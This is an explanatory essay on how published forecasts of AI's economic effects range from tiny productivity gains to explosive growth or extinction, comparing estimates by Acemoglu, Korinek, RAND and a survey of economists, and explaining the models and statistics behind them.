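# How to forecast and report AI outcomes that range from ordinary growth to explosive growth or catastrophe

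## What an AI outcome range is, and how wide the published ones are

An AI outcome range is the span of effects that artificial intelligence might have, usually on economic growth and sometimes on human survival. Economists measure growth with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, or with productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and equipment. In the lowest published figures, AI adds a few hundredths of a percentage point to annual growth, and in the highest, economies grow by more than 15 percent a year. Many AI researchers also see some chance that the technology kills everyone.

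### The Dallas Fed chart

One widely shared chart shows the full range of outcomes, from ordinary growth to explosive growth or extinction. It opens *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article that Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published in June 2025. The chart plots US GDP per person from 1870 to 2024, followed by four lines that continue towards 2050. GDP per person grew very steadily over the historical period, at about 1.9 percent a year, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers. An orange line extends that trend. A green line just above it shows growth if AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. The other two lines depict a "singularity", when AI surpasses human intelligence and the economy starts to change quickly and unpredictably.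 In the benign version, a red line shoots upwards as machines learn to produce everything, and in the other, a purple line drops to zero because humanity is extinct.

An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year for ten years leaves output about 3 percent higher than it would otherwise be, and the gap stays near 3 percent after that. Wynne and Derr estimated this gap at a few thousand dollars per person in 2050. They assigned no probabilities to the four lines. They called the red and purple lines hypothetical and wrote that there is "little empirical evidence that would prompt us to put much weight" on either.

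In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Sean Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University, objected that no model, regression or spreadsheet supports the extreme lines, and that by printing them, a central bank lends its authority to a belief. He is right about the missing model. Wynne and Derr mention that economists have modeled explosive growth, but they give no equation or parameter for the red line. The purple line has a further problem because GDP per person is output divided by population. With nobody alive, the figure is undefined rather than zero, and it would rise before then if machines kept producing while people died.

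Another complaint is that the chart omits the outcomes between its small bump and its near-vertical line. Wynne and Derr took their 0.3 points from the bottom of a range by Goldman Sachs economists, which runs from 0.3 to 3.0 points a year with a median of 1.5. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* points out that the chart never shows the rest of that range. The same article reports that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank thought the chart lacked a "damp squib" scenario, in which the AI bubble deflates and productivity hardly gains.

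The chart circulated without the caveats in its accompanying text. Thornhill's Financial Times column, *Who's right about AI*, said that a central bank had set out to "model" the economics of extinction, although Wynne and Derr's article carries the usual notice that its views are the authors' own. Rogelberg (2026), in *AI's productivity gains are years away*, described the lines as "data" showing three outcomes. Accounts differ even on the modest line. Wynne and Derr's text gives a boost of 0.3 points, Thornhill reports growth of 2.1 percent a year, and Richey reads a boost of 0.2.

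O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, drew a similar but better-documented chart. They took five studies, worked out the growth rate that each implies, and applied it to world GDP per person from 2025 to 2050. A reader can trace every line to a named work, including the one for extinction. But the chart still gives no probabilities, and drawing all five lines equally thick makes the outcomes look equally likely.

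### Putting the estimates on one footing

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate economist at MIT, has published an estimate near the low end. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines do not account for, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, includes 0.1 percentage point a year from AI in its growth forecast, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) adapted Acemoglu's method but used a far larger productivity effect, projected from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, and estimated a gain of about 20 percent over a decade.

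At the higher end, Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes an extreme scenario for 2030 published by the AI company Anthropic. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects nine estimates of extra annual growth from AI, ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent. It also cites scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which annual growth reaches 18 percent.

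These figures measure different things. A level is the size of the economy at a date, and a growth rate is the speed at which the level changes. A total gain is the distance between two levels, one with AI and one without, after some number of years. If AI adds a total gain *G* over *T* years, the extra growth per year is

$$g = (1+G)^{1/T} - 1$$

The last column of the table shows the source's annual figure where it gives one, and the result of this formula otherwise. The Korinek figure excludes an assumed 2 percent of ordinary growth.

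| Estimate | Quantity as published | Horizon | Date | Extra growth per year, in points (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* | Total factor productivity up by at most 0.66% in all | 10 years | 2024 | 0.07 |
| Congressional Budget Office, via AEI | Productivity boost of 0.1 point a year | 2026–2036 | 2026 | 0.1 |
| Wynne and Derr, green line | Productivity growth up by 0.3 points a year | 10 years | 2025 | 0.3 |
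| Goldman Sachs, via Wynne and Derr | Productivity growth up by 0.3 to 3.0 points a year, median 1.5 | 10 years after wide adoption | 2023 | 1.5 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Productivity up by 20% in all | 10 years | 2025 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario, via Financial Express | GDP 32.4% above the path without AI | 2030 | 2026 | about 7, if the gap opens over four years |
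| Korinek's fastest scenario, via AI Frontiers | GDP growth of 18% a year | coming decade | 2024 | 16 |

The column removes one kind of mismatch between the rows, but others remain. Some rows are for GDP and others for productivity. Acemoglu has estimated both, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his GDP figure as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years, about twice his figure for productivity. The Budget Office's number is an official forecast, while the last two rows are scenarios. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which surveyed the productivity estimates for a climate model, also attributes their wide spread to differing methods and time horizons.

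An AI Frontiers article understates the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts because it compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. It sets Acemoglu's gain, which it quotes as 0.71 percent over ten years, against Korinek's 18 percent a year and calls the difference 25-fold. On an annual basis, Korinek's figure adds 16 percentage points to 2 percent growth and Acemoglu's adds 0.07, a factor of more than 200. The gap in the size of the economy after ten years is wider still. Growth of 18 percent a year would leave the economy about 330 percent above a 2 percent path, against 0.71 percent for Acemoglu, a factor of over 460.

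A sceptic's forecast can also look like an enthusiast's, depending on the period over which the gain is spread. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a column by an Oxford researcher, dismisses the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that US growth will reach 10 to 15 percent. It argues that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 percent of the economy, so even if AI doubled productivity there, output would rise by "only 20 percent". The column doesn't say how long this would take. The rise would add 0.6 percentage points a year to growth if spread over thirty years, but 1.8 points if spread over ten, which is more than Goldman's median and six times the boost on the Dallas Fed's green line.

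One scenario can be reported with several different figures. Anthropic's extreme case can be given as a GDP of $44.4 trillion, as a GDP 32.4 percent above the path without AI, or as growth of 15 percent a year. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* describes it as a "nearly 50%" surge over today's economy.

An estimate of extinction risk doesn't fit in the table because it is a probability by a date, which can't be converted into percentage points of growth. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the probability of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

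### Scenarios, conditional forecasts and distributions

A scenario describes a future under stated assumptions, with or without a probability, and people use scenarios to prepare. In February 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, set out three for AI, which Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) describes as ranging from adoption that wrecks the job market to a complete stall. Scenarios cause trouble when readers take them for predictions. The same month, Citrini Research published a hypothetical 2028 in which AI agents replace workers, spending falls and the financial system collapses. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reported that it dragged the Dow Jones index down 1.7 percent in a day, though tariffs were also in the news. Anthropic stresses that its scenarios are not forecasts, as Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* notes.

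A conditional forecast says what the forecaster expects if a particular scenario comes about. In a large survey, economists expected 59.3 percent of working-age Americans to be in the labour force in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. They gave rapid progress a 14 percent probability, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. Quoting the 59.3 percent without the condition would misreport it as their overall forecast.

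To get an unconditional forecast from conditional ones, the forecaster multiplies each by the probability of its scenario and adds the results. The survey's weights are 14 percent for rapid progress, 47 percent for moderate and 39 percent for slow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of growth above 5 percent is 30 percent under rapid progress, 2 percent under moderate and zero under slow. The unconditional chance is then 0.14 × 30 + 0.47 × 2, or about 5 percent. A headline could honestly report either 30 percent or 5 percent, because both figures express the same opinion.

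A full probability distribution covers every possible outcome and assigns each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100 percent. For a bus ride to work, it might be a 60 percent chance of under half an hour, 30 percent of half an hour to forty minutes, and 10 percent of longer. Forecasters seldom publish a full distribution. The Budget Office's 0.1 point is a single number. Goldman's 0.3 to 3.0 gives the ends of a range of estimates, but not the probability that the true value falls outside it.

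### The vocabulary of a distribution

A percentile marks a position in a distribution. If a child's height is at the 90th percentile for her age, 90 percent of children her age are as tall as she is or shorter. A forecaster whose 90th percentile for growth is 4 percent gives a 10 percent chance that growth will be higher than that.

The median, or 50th percentile, is the value with half the probability on each side. If five schoolchildren line up in order of pocket money, the median is the amount the middle child gets, no matter how much the top child gets.

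The mean is the sum of the values divided by their count, and extreme values can shift it a lot. Suppose five flats in a street sell for 200,000, 220,000, 240,000, 260,000 and 1,580,000 dollars. The mean price is 500,000 dollars, although four of the five buyers paid 260,000 or less, and the median is 240,000. Explosive scenarios raise the mean of AI growth forecasts in the same way that the expensive flat raises the mean price.

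The tail of a distribution is the part far from where most of the values lie. Most house fires burn a pan or a curtain, and the rare fire that destroys a whole street is in the tail. Statisticians call a tail fat when the probability of extreme values falls slowly as the values grow.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who says "30 percent chance of rain" on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about thirty of them. The outcome on a single day can't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated.

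### Chance, ignorance and disagreement

Two ranges of the same width can have different causes. When someone rolls a fair die, the range of possible results reflects chance, which no amount of study can reduce. If the die may be loaded and nobody has tested it, the range also reflects ignorance, which a few hundred rolls would remove. If two people have each examined the die, and one says it is fair while the other says it always lands on six, the range reflects their disagreement.

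AI forecasts contain all of these. Chance events, such as a war or a financial crisis, would affect growth in the 2030s whichever theory of AI is right. They can easily change a year's growth by a percentage point or two, but they cannot explain the gap between 2 percent and 18 percent.

Ignorance explains more of the spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reported that hundreds of economists admit they don't know what to expect from AI. An article in AI Frontiers lists three unknowns: whether AI will master work whose success is hard to check, such as diagnosis or teaching; whether regulation and habit will slow its adoption; and whether it can take over research itself. The article proposes watching wages, adoption surveys and patent filings for the answers, and calls the spread of forecasts "not an error term but a disagreement about mechanisms". That seems right,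 and it means the true value may well lie near one end of the range, rather than near the centre as an error term would suggest. The centre may be a value that neither side expects.

Disagreement is the easiest of the three to see, but it is a poor measure of ignorance. O'Neill and colleagues say most of the gap arises because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can, while most economists do not, and because the low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4. Each group can forecast a narrow range while the two together span an enormous one. Experts also sometimes agree closely and are all wrong because they have overlooked the same thing.

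A chart of forecasts can completely hide disagreement among the forecasters. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a survey of economists and AI experts in which the shaded band around the growth forecast runs from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th. The band shows how unsure a typical respondent is, but not how much respondents disagree with one another. Klement reports large disagreement within every group about which scenario is most likely.

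## How economic models produce such different futures

The models behind the lowest and highest growth figures share most of their economics. In each, people and machines do the economy's work, AI takes over some of it, and equations track the effect on output. The results differ so widely because the economists who build the models disagree about how much work AI will take over, how cheaply it will do it, and whether any work will still need a person.

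### Adding up savings task by task

Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* comes down to one multiplication. He treats the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper, and uses a standard result called Hulten's theorem to find the effect on total factor productivity (TFP):

$$\text{gain in TFP} \approx \text{share of the economy in affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

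If a bakery spends 5 percent of its budget on bookkeeping, and software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20 percent, the bakery saves 1 percent of its budget. Savings add up across the economy in the same way, as long as the changes are small and markets work efficiently.

The inputs for the first factor appear in *contra acemoglu on ai*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those, which leaves 4.6 percent. To reach the published total of 0.66 percent, the average saving on these tasks must be about 14 percent:

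$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.143 \approx 0.0066$$

Even if firms used AI on every exposed task and saved twice as much each time, the gain would be a modest 5.7 percent, or a little over half a percentage point a year for ten years.

Acemoglu suspects even his own figure is too high, because early studies measured AI on tasks that are easy to learn and he expects smaller savings on harder ones. In the April 2024 draft of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he therefore lowered his estimate of the ten-year gain from 0.71 percent to less than 0.55 percent.

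Other economists have put different numbers into the same formula. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) takes both factors from newer studies and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reached its 20 percent by adapting the method. The formula can also give larger estimates than Acemoglu's, which is small because he expects firms to use AI on few tasks and to save little on each.

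The forum post's main complaint is that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. That is a fair objection to the paper's scope, because the formula measures a one-time saving and can't show accelerating growth, which might follow if AI sped up scientific research. But leaving research out matters less over ten years than over fifty, because discoveries take time to spread.

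### From small inputs to 15 percent growth

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, presents a larger model built on the same foundation. The extreme scenario for 2030, with growth of 15 percent a year, comes from this paper.

Korinek and colleagues model an economy made up of a vast number of separate tasks, such as reviewing one contract. Each task is done by a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Total output depends on how well different kinds of work can replace one another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The model sets this elasticity at 0.5. At that value, if one kind of work becomes 10 percent cheaper than the rest, buyers want only about 5 percent more of it.

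When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the tasks are complements, like a car's engine and wheels. Cheaper engines don't help much if wheels stay expensive. When AI makes some tasks very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on them and a larger share on the work AI can't do.

Five inputs describe AI, and two more describe how easily workers change jobs. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14 percent of the economy's work and people used it for about 10 percent of that work.

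| Input or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker, rather than helping one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
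| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group of occupations, compared with inside it | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of their staff shortage that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Result: TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Result: GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Result: GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
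| Result: unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three inputs determine productivity, through nearly the same multiplication as Acemoglu's:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

Here *s<sub>L</sub>* is labour's share of income, 0.6. The share of work that AI can affect is *m*, the share of that work for which people use it is *d*, and *a* is the productivity gain, expressed as a logarithm. For the substantial scenario, the product of these four numbers is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. It is 0.007 for the modest scenario and 0.144 for the extreme one. These products are approximations. Korinek and colleagues solved the full equations to get their results.

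The three AI inputs are multiplied together, so the extreme product is 20 times the modest one even though no input is more than three times as large. For the same reason, one low input can undo most of the effect. If AI becomes as capable as in the extreme scenario but people use it for only 20 percent of the work it could do, the product falls from 0.144 to 0.048.

The GDP gain in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario builds up more than twice as fast as the gain Acemoglu estimates. They describe their total as only slightly higher than his, but theirs builds up over about four years and his over ten.

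GDP rises more than TFP in every scenario because AI also attracts investment. When machines replace workers, firms need more data centres and other equipment, and in the extreme scenario the capital stock ends up 56 percent above its path without AI. The results therefore depend heavily on how much capital investors will supply. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. They did not measure this value, and they use it in all three scenarios. If the capital stock grows by only 1 percent, the extreme scenario's GDP gain shrinks from 32 percent to 21 percent, and the average wage ends up 9 percent lower than it would be without AI. If investors supply unlimited capital at an unchanged return, the GDP gain is 43 percent and the average wage ends up 30 percent higher than without AI.

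The two inputs on changing jobs mainly affect unemployment. AI displaces workers from "cognitive" occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and some of them have to look for jobs in construction, care or transport. In the extreme scenario, their searches there are 4 percent as effective as usual, and almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030. Those who keep their jobs earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, while other workers earn about a third more.

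The 15 percent growth rate is for a single year in which AI is still spreading through offices. Growth couldn't stay that high for long in this model because AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers. The boost fades once AI has taken over most of the work in those occupations.

Faster research contributes almost nothing in the model by Korinek and colleagues, which assumes that the economy's research budget grows in line with GDP and that new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In the extreme scenario, research leaves the stock of ideas 0.6 percent above its path without AI by 2030. But the model excludes the process that people who expect explosive growth care about most, in which AI helps to build better AI, so this result gives little support to Acemoglu's decision to leave research out. The economists chose the path of AI's abilities,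 and nothing in the model changes it. They note that the model can't produce a singularity and that its research effects are probably too low.

The model also omits financial crises, slumps in spending, catastrophic risks and robotics. The omission of robotics is the main reason it stops in 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios. Almost all the divergence comes after 2027, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* warns that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs of which path the economy is on.

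The paper's closest thing to a distribution comes from a survey of 10,980 American adults, which asked what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it, how much time it will save and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. Korinek and colleagues ran the model once using the answers of each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent. The middle half of the results ran from 3 to 19 percent, a range that reflects how much the public disagrees rather than how probable each outcome is.

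### When people are no longer essential

Even in the extreme scenario, people do about 70 percent of the economy's work. In models that allow faster growth for longer, that share falls to almost nothing, and the elasticity of substitution determines what happens as it falls.

Suppose machines do some tasks for free and in unlimited quantities, while everybody works on the remaining share of tasks, *h*. If the elasticity *σ* is below one, output can rise to at most

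$$\frac{Y_{\max}}{Y_0} = h^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times its original level. With an elasticity of 0.5, this is 1/*h*². If people still do half the tasks, the economy can become at most 4 times as large, however good the machines are. The limit is 100 times if people do 10 percent of the tasks, and 10,000 times if they do 1 percent. When the human share reaches zero, the limit disappears.

A lower elasticity makes human work a tighter bottleneck. At 0.25, an economy in which people do 10 percent of the tasks could grow to only about 22 times its original size, instead of 100. Jones and Tonetti (2026), cited by Korinek and colleagues, used evidence on how easily firms swap capital for labour to put bounds on the elasticity, and assumed a value below 0.5. But economists haven't settled on a value, and some published estimates are above one, in which case the economy could grow without limit even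 while people still do half the tasks.

Once machines can do everything, investment has a different effect. Today a second laptop adds little to the output of an office worker who already has one. If machines needed no workers, twice as many machines could produce twice as much, including more machines. Output would then be proportional to the capital stock *K*, at a rate *B*:

$$Y = BK, \qquad g = sB - \delta$$

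Full automation alone doesn't guarantee explosive growth, because the machines also have to be cheap for what they produce. If people invest 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output, as it is in the Anthropic model, then growth is 0.25 / 3.5 − 0.05, or an ordinary 2 percent or so a year. Growth rises to about 9 percent if each unit of capital produces twice as much, and to about 16 percent if it produces three times as much. It accelerates further if the machines do research that makes them even cheaper.

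In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines gradually master more complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex people's tasks can be, and enough of the work is highly complex, people always have something left to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

If machines took over 7 percent of the remaining human tasks each time the complexity they could handle doubled, people would still do about half of the original tasks after ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold advance. If machines took over half of the remaining tasks with each doubling, people would do only about one in a thousand. Nobody has measured how complex all human work is, so forecasters can't check which case is closer to the truth.

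Korinek and Suh also found that wages can fall well before full automation. This happens when machines displace workers faster than the economy builds up capital, which leaves too many workers for the available equipment. A resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land, can also become a new bottleneck for growth.

JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides from a training institute in Vienna, summarises the argument. In the industrial age, people could build more machines, but labour was a bottleneck. With advanced AI, they could produce more labour as well. The slides also list scenarios that the speaker considers more than 10 percent likely, starting with business as usual.

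### RAND's simulation of two worlds

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the think tank RAND, compared an economy in which people remain essential with one in which they don't. In his "Tool World", AI only helps people to work and do research. In his "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers entirely, and firms can create more of them by buying computing hardware. The two production functions are

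$$Y_{\text{tool}} = K^{\alpha}\,(A L_H)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad Y_{\text{agent}} = K^{\alpha}\,\big(A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\big)^{1-\alpha}$$

where *K* is ordinary capital, *A* is technology, *L<sub>H</sub>* is the number of human workers and *L<sub>AI</sub>* the number of AI agents. The multiplier *ω* is the number of people whose work one agent can do. Because the formula simply adds agents to people, it contains no task for which a person is essential. Sytsma chose this assumption deliberately, to obtain an upper bound on the benefits of autonomous AI.

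In Agent World, the economy spends part of its output on computing hardware, which runs more agents. The agents raise output, which leaves more money for hardware the next year. The price of computing also falls by 15 percent a year, so the same money buys about 26 times as much in 2045 as in 2025. Agents also do research, which raises *A*. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can grow faster than the hardware, which roughly represents AI helping to replicate itself.

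Sytsma simulated the years 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, each time with a different random combination of inputs. Tool World grew by 2.0 percent a year on average, against 1.8 percent without AI. Agent World averaged 5.8 percent, with a median of 4.6. It outgrew Tool World by more than 10 percentage points a year in some runs. In about 2 percent of runs, it grew slightly more slowly than Tool World because agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

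The few fastest runs have an even stronger effect on average GDP. On average, Agent World's GDP in 2045 was 3.55 times Tool World's, but an economy growing at the median rate of 4.6 percent for twenty years would end up only about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2.0 percent. Sytsma's report describes the difference as "three times" in one place and "nearly four times" in another, both well above the difference in a typical run.

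The results of Sytsma's simulation depend on the ranges from which he drew its inputs, so its thousand random draws do not measure probability. He graded the evidence for each range himself. He called capital's share of output "well-established" and the share of GDP that goes into computing, from 0.3 to 10 percent, "weakly grounded". He called the productivity of agents and the number of agents that a unit of hardware can run "highly speculative", and the timing and strength of self-replication "pure speculation".

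The inputs with the weakest evidence matter most. In Sytsma's test, the number of agents per unit of hardware best predicted the growth gap, and its highest value is a thousand times its lowest. Spending on computing and the research ability of agents were also important. Sytsma caps the productivity of an AI researcher at that of 10 human researchers in his text but 20 in his table. He also assumed that each agent is at least as productive as a person, although he acknowledges that current systems may not be.

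The results also depend on how the modeller spreads the draws across a range. If every value for agents per unit of hardware were equally likely, about 90 percent of the runs would use a value within a factor of ten of the maximum, compared with only a third if every factor of ten were equally likely. Both are reasonable ways to express ignorance, but the first produces many more runs with fast growth, so a result that appears in 5 percent of the runs doesn't necessarily have a 5 percent chance of happening.

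The simulation also leaves out many things that could slow or stop growth. Agent World assumes that researchers have solved AI safety, so none of the thousand runs contains a catastrophe. Some runs have billions of AI workers, but the model has no explicit limit on electricity. Sytsma warns that the results are not predictions and probably emphasise the benefits.

### Between ordinary and explosive growth

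The two worlds are extremes, and Sytsma expects a gradual shift towards Agent World. Companies already use AI both as a tool and as an agent, and some industries adopt it much faster than others.

The equations also allow a gradual transition. In the bottleneck formula with an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum size of the economy rises by about 2 percent in a year if the human share of tasks falls by 1 percent. It rises by about 6 percent if the share falls by 3 percent, and by nearly 16 percent if the share falls by 7 percent. Every rate of growth between ordinary and explosive corresponds to some speed of automation. Similarly, a user who enters values between two scenarios in the Anthropic model gets a result between them. Korinek and colleagues point out that the same mechanisms operate in all three of their scenarios, which differ only in "size and speed".

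Change could also be faster and less even, because the last human tasks limit output so much. Reducing the human share of tasks from 100 to 10 percent raises the limit on output a hundredfold, and reducing it from 10 to 1 percent raises it a hundredfold again. Two economies that have both automated nearly everything could therefore have very different futures. Sytsma found signs of a similar threshold in research. Runs in which agents made up less than a quarter of researchers gained little, while those with at least 90 percent grew at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045. This isn't clean evidence of a threshold, because the runs with the most AI researchers also tended to have cheap and plentiful agents, which raise output in other ways.

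Feedback between growth and AI progress could also make the transition more abrupt. Korinek and colleagues set the path of AI progress in advance, and Sytsma gave each simulated economy a fixed rate of spending on computing. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lets investment respond to the economy. Investment pays for computing power, which improves AI, and better AI automates more tasks and so leaves more output to invest. Adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly, slow this cycle down. For example, a company that needs ten data centres in one year will pay more for each than a company that builds one a year. Users can change the assumptions in an online version to make either the feedback or the costs more influential.

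None of these models rules out moderately fast growth of, say, 6 or 8 percent a year. A forecaster who considers such growth unlikely must believe that automation will either stall early or continue until people have almost nothing left to do.

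## When a forecast has two peaks, and whether AI forecasts do

A forecaster may expect either ordinary growth or explosive growth, and not much in between. On a graph with growth rates along the bottom and probability as the height, this belief has two peaks with a valley between them. Statisticians call such a distribution bimodal. They usually build it as a mixture, which combines simpler distributions and weights each by its probability. For two regimes, meaning two classes of futures that each follow their own mechanism, the formula is

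$$f(x) = w\,f_1(x) + (1-w)\,f_2(x)$$

Here *x* is the growth rate, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the distributions of growth in the two regimes, and *w* is the probability of the regime that *f*<sub>1</sub> describes.

Suppose a traveller to an island thinks there is an 80 percent chance the ferry is running. The trip takes about an hour by ferry and about four hours by road and bridge. Her forecast of the travel time is a mixture with *w* = 0.8, with a tall peak near one hour and a small one near four. If the road took only ten minutes longer than the ferry, her forecast would still be a mixture, but the two peaks would merge into one.

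### Four things that people call bimodal

The traveller's forecast is bimodal in the strict sense, because one person's belief has two peaks. People also use the word when experts split into two camps. If one doctor expects a patient to recover in two weeks and another expects it to take six months, a graph of their answers has two peaks even though each doctor's forecast has only one.

A chart of scenarios can look bimodal too. The gap between the green and red lines on the Dallas Fed chart looks like a valley between two peaks, but Wynne and Derr never said that growth in that range was unlikely.

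People also use the word for forecasts with a single peak and a long tail. A growth forecast could peak near 2 percent and give some probability to rates all the way up to 20 percent. It would allow for explosive growth, but growth of 6 percent would be more likely than growth of 15 percent. In a forecast with two peaks, 6 percent could be less likely than 15 percent. A finance ministry deciding whether to plan for 6 percent growth needs to know which shape its forecasters have in mind.

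Asking one person for the probabilities of several bands of equal width shows whether their forecast has two peaks. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance to growth between 0 and 5 percent, a 5 percent chance to growth between 5 and 10 percent, and a 25 percent chance to growth between 10 and 15 percent has a forecast with two peaks. The bands must be equally wide because a narrow band gets a low probability even at the top of a peak.

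### A test for two peaks

When both parts of a mixture are normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, a simple test can rule out a second peak. It uses the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean. In a normal distribution, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean. If the two means are *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *μ*<sub>2</sub> and the standard deviations are *σ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>2</sub>, the mixture has a single peak whenever

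$$|\mu_1 - \mu_2| \le 2\,\min(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

The reason is easiest to see with two bell curves that are equally wide and equally likely. A bell curve is domed within one standard deviation of its mean and flares outwards beyond that. If the means are less than two standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them is within one standard deviation of both. Both curves are domed there, so their sum is too, and it can't dip at that point.

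Men, for example, are on average about 13 centimetres taller than women, and the standard deviation within each sex is about 7 centimetres. The averages would have to differ by more than about 14 centimetres, twice the standard deviation, to produce two peaks. A graph of all adults' heights therefore has one broad peak, even though it combines two groups that differ.

If the means are further apart than the limit, the forecast may have a second peak, depending on the weights. An unlikely regime needs a wider gap to form its own peak, because it can otherwise disappear into the slope of a likely one.

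### What 69 economists expect

The best data for this test are in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), the survey behind the scenario weights quoted earlier. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

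Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey. Most of the 69 economists study growth and technology, 24 work on AI, and just two came from the survey's list of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to match the invited group in experience and continent, but this can't correct for any difference of opinion between economists who agree to spend eight hours on AI forecasts and those who decline.

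Each of the three scenarios describes what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
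- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe abilities but not adoption, so respondents could assume that regulation or habit would delay the use of even very capable systems.

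On average, the economists gave a weight of 38.6 percent to slow progress, 47.4 percent to moderate and 14.0 percent to rapid. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. Respondents then forecast average annual GDP growth over two five-year periods, overall and under each scenario. The table shows the median forecast for each group, in percent a year.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid (median 10th to 90th percentile) |
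|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 (2.5 to 7.1) |

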